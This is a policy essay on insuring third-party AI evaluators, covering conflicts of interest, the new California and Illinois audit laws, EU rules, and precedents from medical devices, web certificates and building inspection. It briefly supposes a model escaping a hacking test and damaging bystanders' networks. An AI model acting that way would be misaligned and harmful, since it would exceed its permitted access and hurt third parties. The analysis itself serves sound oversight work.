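Trout identifies another weakness of a single dominant insurer, which applies especially to evaluators. Under a negligence rule, courts usually judge a defendant's care by what is normal in its profession. A mutual that insures the whole profession has a reason to make every member meet that standard, but much less reason to raise it. If repeated tests became normal, members that skipped them would start losing lawsuits, and the mutual would have to pay. It might therefore improve the worst evaluators' methods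 but slow improvement among the best.

Trout would avoid this by making developers strictly liable, so that better industry standards could not increase what they owed. Under the same rule, however, evaluators would have to pay for harm from dangers that no reasonable test could have found. A better remedy for evaluators would be to have a body outside the mutual, such as a regulator or the AI Evaluator Forum, decide what counts as good practice.

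### Who judges the evaluators?

Insurers that cover AI companies already depend on evaluations. Armilla, for example, told Buckley's panel that technical evaluations of AI systems are core inputs to its underwriting. A report by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, recommends that insurers base their terms partly on whether a customer has hired an independent assessor. Wahl (2026) endorses the idea in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*. He works for Armilla, which would gain business from the change, as would evaluators.

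An insurer that relies on evaluators because it can't judge AI risk itself may be equally unable to judge an evaluator that applies for insurance. It could ask a second evaluator to assess the first, but the two may use the same benchmarks and miss the same problems, and the second would be reviewing a competitor. Hiring its own specialists would avoid this, but few insurers have enough evaluator customers to pay for them. An evaluator's record of missed problems is a more promising way to judge its work, because it depends on what models turned out to do and not on another expert's opinion.

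One advantage of having the same insurer cover a developer and its evaluator is that the insurer has more reason to check the evaluator's work. Suppose an insurer relies on an evaluator's report to sell a developer a $50 million policy, and also sells the evaluator a $5 million policy. A serious mistake in the report could cost the insurer $55 million instead of $5 million. If a $50,000 check of the evaluator's work cut the chance of such a mistake by 0.2 percentage points, it would reduce the insurer's expected losses by $110,000, which is more than the check costs. The reduction would be only $10,000 if the insurer covered the evaluator alone.

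But an insurer that covers both the developer and the evaluator may also want the evaluator to keep quiet about a dangerous model. If the evaluator discovers the danger after the developer's policy begins, publishing the discovery could lead to claims against the developer. The insurer would still want the developer to fix the problem, but it might prefer to keep the discovery private. An evaluator that needs to renew its own policy with the same insurer would find it hard to object.

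Selling standards or audits gives insurers a further conflict of interest. In principle, an insurer with its own standard, such as AIUC, has a reason to certify carefully because it pays for failures. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much the insurer earns from certification. Suppose an insurer makes $20,000 on an ordinary policy, and an applicant's weak controls would add $50,000 to its expected claims. It would expect to lose $30,000, so it should refuse the applicant. If it also makes $40,000 from the certificate, it would expect to gain $10,000, so it has a reason to approve the applicant.

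The insurer's financial stake also protects the public only against losses that the policy covers. If the policy excludes biological weapons, the insurer can certify a model without checking closely for that danger and lose nothing if the certificate proves wrong. A certificate should therefore state which harms the insurer would have to pay for.

Personal connections can raise similar questions. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, states that AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani sat on METR's board at the time and had previously been METR's chief operating officer. He knows more about evaluators' work than most insurers do, which would be valuable in an underwriter. But if AIUC ever insured METR or set rules for METR's competitors, those competitors could reasonably ask whether AIUC treated everyone alike. Nothing suggests that AIUC has insured METR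 or set such rules. The usual remedy would be for Dattani to take no part in those decisions.

The nuclear industry partly separates grading from insurance. INPO grades the plants and NEIL sells the insurance, so INPO earns no premium by passing a bad plant. Both organizations still belong to the industry they watch, and the federal regulator supervises the plants independently.

### If insurers hired the evaluators

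Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed in 2002 that insurers should choose and pay companies' auditors. The Enron scandal had drawn attention to an old problem with auditors depending on income from the companies they audit. Under Ronen's plan, a company would buy insurance that compensated investors for losses caused by false accounts. The insurer would examine the company, offer a coverage limit and a premium, and hire the auditor. The company would publish the terms, and investors could treat a high limit at a low premium as a sign that the accounts were reliable. Companies and regulators did not widely adopt the idea, so there is little direct evidence of how it would work.

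An AI developer would buy insurance against harm from a new model, and the insurer would hire an evaluator before agreeing to cover it. The evaluator would no longer lose its client by finding a danger. The insurer would want an accurate answer because it would pay claims if the report were too reassuring and lose a customer if it were too alarming. The Gujarat experiment, which also took the choice of auditor away from the factories, suggests that this change can make reports more truthful.

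The plan would also solve the problem of low limits, because the insurer would be liable for claims on the developer's policy as well as the evaluator's. With a $50 million policy, the largest that Munich Re offers, the $300,000 of extra tests would save the insurer $500,000. If the developer acted on only half of the warnings, the saving would fall to $250,000, less than the tests cost. But the insurer, unlike the evaluator, could refuse to cover the developer until it had fixed what the evaluator found.

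The evaluator's liability would become simpler too. The insurer would bear the first loss from a bad report, and could either sue the evaluator or agree in advance not to. If the insurer agreed not to sue, the evaluator would need less insurance of its own, and its main financial reason to be careful would be the hope of more work from that insurer.

Evaluators would still face pressure, however, because a developer that couldn't choose its evaluator could still choose its insurer, and might pick one known for hiring undemanding evaluators. Cyber insurance customers already behaved similarly. Ronen relied on investors to notice when a company had weak cover, but the people at risk from an AI model may never see the policy. A regulator could limit shopping for lenient insurers by requiring a minimum level of cover from insurers it had approved, or by assigning evaluators at random from a qualified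 list, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

An insurer would also have little reason to publish what it learned. METR's reports are useful partly because rivals, governments and the public can read them, while an underwriting report normally stays in the insurer's files. The contract would need to give the evaluator a right to publish, subject to security limits.

Finally, the insurer would pay only for tests of harms that it covered. If its policy covered hacking but excluded biological weapons, it would hire someone to test the model's hacking ability but not its ability to help make biological weapons. Donors, governments or the developer would still have to pay for the biological weapons tests and decide how to judge the evaluator.

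## Compulsory cover for certifiers: amounts, costs and what happens when insurers withdraw

A government could make insurance a condition of practising, as many do for lawyers and surveyors. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws that set rules for AI auditors, but none of these laws requires an auditor to have insurance, a bond or a minimum amount of capital.

### What the state laws ask of auditors

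California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from offering, selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with a state agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, its certifications, a short description of its services and its standard operating procedure. It must keep the evidence behind each audit for at least ten years, but it doesn't have to show that it could pay a claim during those years.

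The other law creates a higher status, the independent verification organization, for auditors that the state recognizes as experts in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider an applicant's methods, technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence. It must also decide when to suspend an organization. The factors it must weigh include false statements and lapses in cybersecurity, but not insolvency or loss of insurance.

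Both laws leave room for an insurance rule later. The criteria in SB 813 are a minimum, so the agency could add an insurance criterion. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt regulations that are "reasonably necessary" to carry out the law, as well as further standards of professional conduct. An auditor could object that buying insurance has little to do with conduct, and it is unclear whether that objection would succeed.

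Illinois goes further than California by requiring large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In July, DLA Piper (2026) described the law as the only American AI law with such a requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The act's penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, fall on developers. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations but preserves remedies under other laws, so the victim of a careless audit would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

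Proposals for stricter rules have also focused on independence and access. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic proposed that the law require developers to engage independent evaluators. The conditions quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) address conflicts of interest, access to models, confidentiality and the right to publish, but not insurance.

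An early version of SB 813 would have made a certifier's finances much more important. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), that version gave developers of certified models a rebuttable presumption against liability, so a court would have assumed the developer was not liable until the victim showed otherwise. Victims would have had more reason to sue the certifier, which might have had no money to pay them. The final law only makes an audit relevant evidence in a case about harm from AI. The developer remains the main defendant, which may be why California's legislators could leave the auditor's finances alone.

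### Europe requires insurance, but not for frontier evaluators

The European Union requires some AI assessors to carry liability insurance. Under its AI Act, national authorities designate organizations called notified bodies to check certain high-risk AI systems against the law's requirements. Article 31(9) of the Act requires these bodies to take out "appropriate liability insurance", without specifying an amount, unless their government accepts the liability or does the assessment itself.

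An evaluator that tests a general-purpose model for OpenAI or Anthropic is not acting as a notified body, so this rule does not apply to it. The EU's AI Office can evaluate these models itself, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to help. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, those experts must meet the criteria for the law's scientific panel, not those for notified bodies. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added more detailed rules, which require the Commission to consider an expert's information security and contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't mention insurance or capital. The Commission could still ask for insurance, since it writes the selection criteria for each call for experts.

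An evaluator would therefore need cover under Article 31 only if it also became a notified body for high-risk systems. It would then have to work out what cover was "appropriate", and much can depend on the answer, as the example of medical devices shows.

### The breast-implant maker that could not pay

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women around the world already had the implants. PIP soon went into liquidation. Its insurance policy covered only harm in France, and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality did not prevent such a limit. Most victims could therefore collect little or nothing from the manufacturer.

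Many of them turned to TÜV Rheinland, the German certification group that had been PIP's notified body. It had approved PIP's quality system and inspected the factory, but PIP had hidden the industrial silicone before the visits. TÜV Rheinland argued that it was also a victim of the fraud, and that its job had been to check PIP's procedures and documents, not the implants.

The courts took years to decide whether that was a good defence. In 2013 a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, France's highest civil court set that reversal aside in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. It left the question of whether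 patients could sue to each country's law.

In another case, the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland in January 2017 to pay a provisional €60 million to 20,000 women, or €3,000 each. With yearly revenue of around €2 billion, TÜV Rheinland could pay this while it appealed. The hypothetical evaluator, with $2 million in assets and a $5 million policy, could have paid each woman at most $350.

The directive in force at the time already required notified bodies for medical devices to have liability insurance, but it named no amount either. The EU's 2017 replacement requires the value of the insurance to reflect where the body works, how much it does and how risky the devices are. The insurance must also cover cases in which the body has to suspend or withdraw a certificate. The later AI Act again uses only the word "appropriate". National authorities could borrow the medical device wording when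 they decide whether a notified body for AI has enough cover.

The PIP case also shows a weakness in relying on the certifier as a second source of compensation. A manufacturer's fraud can leave thousands of people claiming at once against the same certifier over the same factory, possibly under a single policy limit. An AI developer that deceived its evaluator could cause the same problem.

### Three ways to set the amount

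Regulators in other fields have used flat sums, formulas and estimates of the largest likely loss.

California requires firms that verify companies' greenhouse-gas emissions reports to carry at least $4 million of professional liability insurance and to keep it for three years after finishing a job. Three years would have been long enough to cover the hospital's claim in the earlier example, which arrived 20 months after the evaluator's report. At a 2% yearly chance of a full claim, $4 million of cover would cost the hypothetical evaluator about $80,000 a year before the insurer's expenses. A flat minimum is easy to check, but it is the same for a firm that verifies one small factory as for one that verifies a dozen refineries.

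In website security, certifiers and the auditors who check them must carry different fixed amounts of insurance. The certifiers, called certificate authorities, are companies that confirm who runs a website so that browsers can trust it. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of these companies and browser makers, has long required authorities that issue its most thoroughly checked certificates to carry $5 million of E&O insurance and $2 million of general liability insurance. An authority with at least $500 million in liquid assets may insure itself instead. The private firms that audit certificate authorities need only $1 million of E&O cover.

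The auditors are closer to AI evaluators, because both examine companies whose mistakes could harm millions of people. Their lower requirement makes sense if the certificate authority pays most of the damages, but the authority may go bankrupt. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. The company was bankrupt about three weeks after the break-in became public. An auditor's $1 million of cover would have paid each person affected very little.

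The European Banking Authority (EBA) uses a formula to set the minimum insurance cover for firms that start payments from customers' bank accounts without ever holding the money. EU law requires these firms to have professional indemnity insurance or a similar guarantee because they don't need much capital to operate. Under the EBA's 2017 guidelines, the minimum depends on the refund claims a firm has received, the number and total value of its payments, and any other business it does. Here is the result for an invented firm.

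| Part of the formula | The firm's past year | Cover required |
|---|---|---|
| Refund claims | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Number of payments | 200,000 | €36,500 |
| Value of payments | €20 million | €977,500 |
| Other business | None | €0 |
| Total | | €1,044,000 |

Most of the total comes from the value of the payments. The formula takes 40% of the first €500,000, 25% of the next €500,000, 10% of the next €4 million, 5% of the next €5 million and 0.025% of everything above €10 million. For this firm, those bands produce €200,000, €125,000, €400,000, €250,000 and €2,500. This component grows quickly for a small firm but very little above €10 million, so handling €200 million instead of €20 million would add only €45,000.

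A formula could also reflect an evaluator's record and volume of work, but it would need a measure of potential harm. The value of a payment is a fair guide to the loss if it goes astray, but an evaluator's fee doesn't indicate how much harm could follow from its report, because a $300,000 assessment might precede a $500 million loss. The number of people expected to use the model would be a better measure, though it would miss dangers such as biological weapons, where one user could do most of the damage.

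American rules for commercial space launches base the required insurance on the damage an accident could cause. Before it licenses a launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the "maximum probable loss". For harm to the public, this is the amount that losses have only about a one-in-10-million chance of exceeding. The FAA considers how the rocket might fail, where the debris would fall and how many people and buildings are there. The launch company must then insure against claims up to that amount. The law caps the requirement at $500 million, or at the most cover available on the world market at a reasonable cost if that is less.

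This method would suit a dangerous hacking test. An engineer can list the networks that a model could reach if it escaped and estimate the cost of repairing them, much as the FAA maps the area under a rocket's path. The method would work badly for a report. The hypothetical evaluator in the worked case has a 2% chance each year of contributing to a $500 million loss, so any threshold as strict as the FAA's would require at least $500 million of cover, which nobody would sell it. The 2% figure is also invented, whereas the FAA has decades of rocket failures to learn from.

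### When insurers would not cover building inspectors

These methods all depend on an insurer being willing to sell the required policy. After fires in buildings with combustible cladding (outer panels that can burn), private building inspectors in England and Australia could no longer rely on that.

In England, a builder can choose a private firm instead of the local council to check that a project meets the building regulations. These firms, formerly called approved inspectors, needed cover for each project under a government-approved insurance scheme. After a fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017 and killed 72 people, insurers began to worry about every building with similar cladding. The inspectors' policies were claims-made, so an insurer that renewed one took on claims over buildings the firm had approved years before.

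Insurers raised their prices, excluded cladding or other fire-safety claims, or stopped insuring inspectors. The government's requirements were broader than the policies on offer, so even a firm willing to pay could be unable to comply. In 2019 at least two inspectors, Greendoor and Aedis (one of the largest in the country), could not get the cover they needed and stopped work. Councils had to take over inspecting half-finished buildings, where concrete or plasterboard might hide work their staff had never seen.

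The government relaxed its requirements that year so that narrower policies would qualify. Parliament ended the system of government-approved insurance schemes in the Building Safety Act 2022. Private inspectors must now register with a building safety regulator, which expects them, under its conduct rules, to have adequate insurance. A firm can therefore stay in business when the insurance market changes, but a building owner has less assurance that the firm's policy covers fire.

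In November 2014 a cigarette on a balcony started a fire that spread up the cladding of the Lacrosse tower in Melbourne, Australia. Nobody died, but the apartment owners sued. In February 2019 a tribunal ordered the builder to pay them more than A$5.7 million, and allowed the builder to recover most of the money from its professional advisers. It held the fire engineer 39% responsible, the building surveyor 33% and the architect 25%. The surveyor, who had issued the building permit, was therefore liable for about A$1.9 million.

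That decision matters for evaluators because the owners didn't have to sue the surveyor. The builder paid and then passed on almost all the cost. An AI developer that had compensated a hospital might likewise try to recover part of the money from an evaluator that had approved its model, so the evaluator's policy could end up paying a rich developer instead of the victim.

Australian states generally required surveyors to have professional indemnity insurance to keep their licences. By the middle of 2019, every policy surveyors could find excluded cladding that broke the building rules. Victoria, New South Wales and Queensland changed their requirements that year to accept these policies. This kept surveyors at work, but the compulsory insurance no longer covered the risk that most worried the public. In July 2019 Victoria announced a A$600 million programme to repair the most dangerous buildings,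 paid for partly by a levy on new building permits.

Both governments let inspectors keep working with less insurance cover. They probably had no other quick option, because construction would have slowed or stopped without inspectors. A state that required insurance for AI auditors could face the same choice. The AI exclusions described earlier could be worse than the cladding exclusions, because a broad AI exclusion leaves an evaluator uninsured for almost all its work, whereas a building surveyor with a cladding exclusion is still insured for faulty stairs and drains.

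If insurers withdrew, it would be a particular problem in Illinois, where large AI developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028 or risk a penalty. If the state also required auditors to be insured, developers could break the law simply because no insured auditor was available. English councils could take over from Aedis because they already employed building inspectors, but few public bodies could take over an audit of a frontier model at short notice.

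### What compulsory cover would cost

For the hypothetical evaluator with a $3 million budget, the price depends mostly on the limit. If the chance of a claim for the full amount is 2% a year, expected claims on a $5 million limit are $100,000 a year, or about 3% of the budget. On a $30 million limit, the level at which the extra tests in the worked case would pay for themselves, expected claims are $600,000 a year, or 20% of the budget. If the insurer spent 60% of its premiums on claims and the rest on expenses and profit, the yearly premiums would be about $167,000 and $1 million.

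The larger figure is probably too high, because many claims would be for less than $30 million. Trout's range for technology E&O premiums, 0.3% to 3% of the limit, gives $90,000 to $900,000 for the same cover. If the evaluator couldn't raise more money, a $600,000 premium would force it to cut its yearly assessments from ten to eight.

A flat requirement burdens the smallest organizations most. The next table compares the same two premiums, before insurers' expenses, with evaluators' spending in 2024.

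| Evaluator | Spending | Cost of a $5m limit | Cost of a $30m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | $1.5m | 6.7% | 40% |
| Hypothetical evaluator | $3.0m | 3.3% | 20% |
| METR | $8.2m | 1.2% | 7.3% |
| FAR.AI | $8.6m | 1.2% | 7.0% |

The comparison assumes that all four evaluators are equally likely to face a claim, although one that does more work would probably pay a higher premium. METR and FAR.AI have also raised a lot of money since 2024, which would make the premium easier to afford.

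Auditors would pay for insurance on top of other regulatory costs. AB 1405 lets the agency charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the programme. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split the lower amount equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, as much as the hypothetical evaluator would pay for its $5 million policy. The final programme may cost less, and the legislature could fund part of it from other sources. But a regulator that adds an insurance requirement should count both the fee and the premium when it considers what a small auditor can afford.

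### Who would leave, and who would gain

An evaluator with paying clients could pass much of the cost on to them. A $600,000 premium spread over ten assessments would add $60,000 to each fee. Illinois's audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even the whole premium would be less than 0.12% of such a developer's revenue. These developers would probably pay the higher fee, since the law would oblige them to hire somebody.

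Evaluators without client fees, such as METR or a university group that tests public models, would have to ask donors to cover the premiums or stop doing work that required insurance. Those that stopped would do so because of how they are funded, which has little to do with how careful they are. Some of the lost work would be the kind that developers are least likely to pay for, such as an unflattering report on a model already on sale.

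Before California passed its laws, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, made a broader objection, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis, that AI auditing was immature and lacked the resources to meet a legal requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) answers that regulation can itself create auditors. It credits much of the growth in AI auditing to a 2021 New York City law that required audits of hiring software, and names Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl as examples. Compulsory insurance, unlike compulsory audits, adds to auditors' costs without bringing them customers. New York's example is therefore more encouraging for a state that introduces both requirements together than for one that requires insurance from evaluators whose work nobody has to buy.

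Large accounting firms would have an advantage because they already buy or arrange professional liability cover and can spread its cost over a very large business. AB 1405 also helps them by treating a licensed accounting firm as meeting its rules on audit reports and independence if the firm follows the accounting profession's own standards and its report covers the required subjects. An evaluator without an accounting licence has to meet those rules directly.

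These accounting firms may not have enough people who understand frontier models, but Illinois accepts experience of engaging such people as contractors or employees. A firm could sign the audit and pay an evaluator to do the technical work. Victims could then sue a much richer defendant, and the evaluator would gain a steady client. The accounting firm's lawyers would have a say in what the evaluator reported, and would probably want it to carry its own insurance so that the firm could recover its losses if the evaluator made a mistake.

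If a few large firms did most audits, their mistakes would also be more likely to coincide. Four firms already audit most of the world's largest listed companies. One firm's flawed method could affect several AI developers at once, and regulators might hesitate to suspend a firm that nobody could replace. Large firms often sell consulting and tax advice to the same technology companies, which makes their independence harder to judge than that of a small nonprofit with one line of work.

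### Making a requirement that small evaluators can meet

A regulator could scale the required limit to the evaluator's budget. If the limit equalled one year's spending and the chance of a full claim was 2%, every evaluator would pay about 2% of its budget in premiums, before the insurer's expenses. Based on their 2024 figures, Palisade Research would need $1.5 million of cover and METR $8.2 million. But a bystander hurt by an escaped model would then receive less for the same damage if a small organization had run the test.

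Tiers based on the danger of the work would avoid that. A regulator might require no cover for a report on a public model, $1 million for an audit of a developer's paperwork, $5 million for tests of an unreleased model, and an amount based on the possible damage for a hacking test. An evaluator doing only the first two kinds of work would pay perhaps $20,000 a year, and could buy extra cover for a single hacking test. These amounts are only illustrative. Each tier would need a clear boundary, because evaluators would have a reason to describe their work as belonging to a cheaper tier.

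Developers could also pay for cover through the separate per-assessment policies described earlier. If the hypothetical evaluator's 2% yearly risk were spread evenly over ten assessments, each would have a 0.2% chance of a claim, and a $30 million policy for one of them would cost $60,000 before expenses. Covering all ten would still cost $600,000, but the cost would fall on companies that could afford it, and a claim over one assessment would not use up the cover for another. American launch law similarly requires the launch company's policy to protect its contractors and customers as well, so a small supplier does not have to buy hundreds of millions of dollars of insurance itself.

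Illinois's ban on financial interests between auditors and developers might complicate having developers pay for auditors' cover. The act lets a developer pay an auditor for its services, which would probably include a premium built into a fixed fee. A long-term promise to pay the auditor's liabilities looks more like a financial interest, because the auditor would then depend on the developer's survival. California's SB 813 raises a similar concern because it requires the agency to consider whether an organization has any operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. A state that wants developers to pay for cover should say in the law that a prepaid policy doesn't break these rules.

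An exemption for unpaid research would protect groups that have no client to charge. California's registration rule in AB 1405 already comes close to such an exemption. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, and it requires registration only for audits of the controls that state law requires. A nonprofit that tested a public chatbot on its own initiative would not normally have to register, so an insurance rule attached to registration would not affect it.

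The exemption for unpaid work should cover publishing findings, but not running dangerous tests. If a hacking test escaped and damaged a bystander's systems, the repairs would cost just as much whether or not the tester was paid. "Unpaid" would also need a definition, because some evaluators receive non-cash support, such as METR's free model credits.

Any compulsory rule should also state in advance what happens if insurers withdraw. It could let the regulator declare that cover is unavailable at a reasonable price and then accept, for a fixed period, a lower limit, a deposit or a developer's prepaid guarantee. During that period, each audit report could list the harms for which the auditor had no insurance. People relying on the report would have less protection than the law was meant to provide, as apartment owners in Melbourne did, but they would at least know about the gap before they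 suffered a loss.
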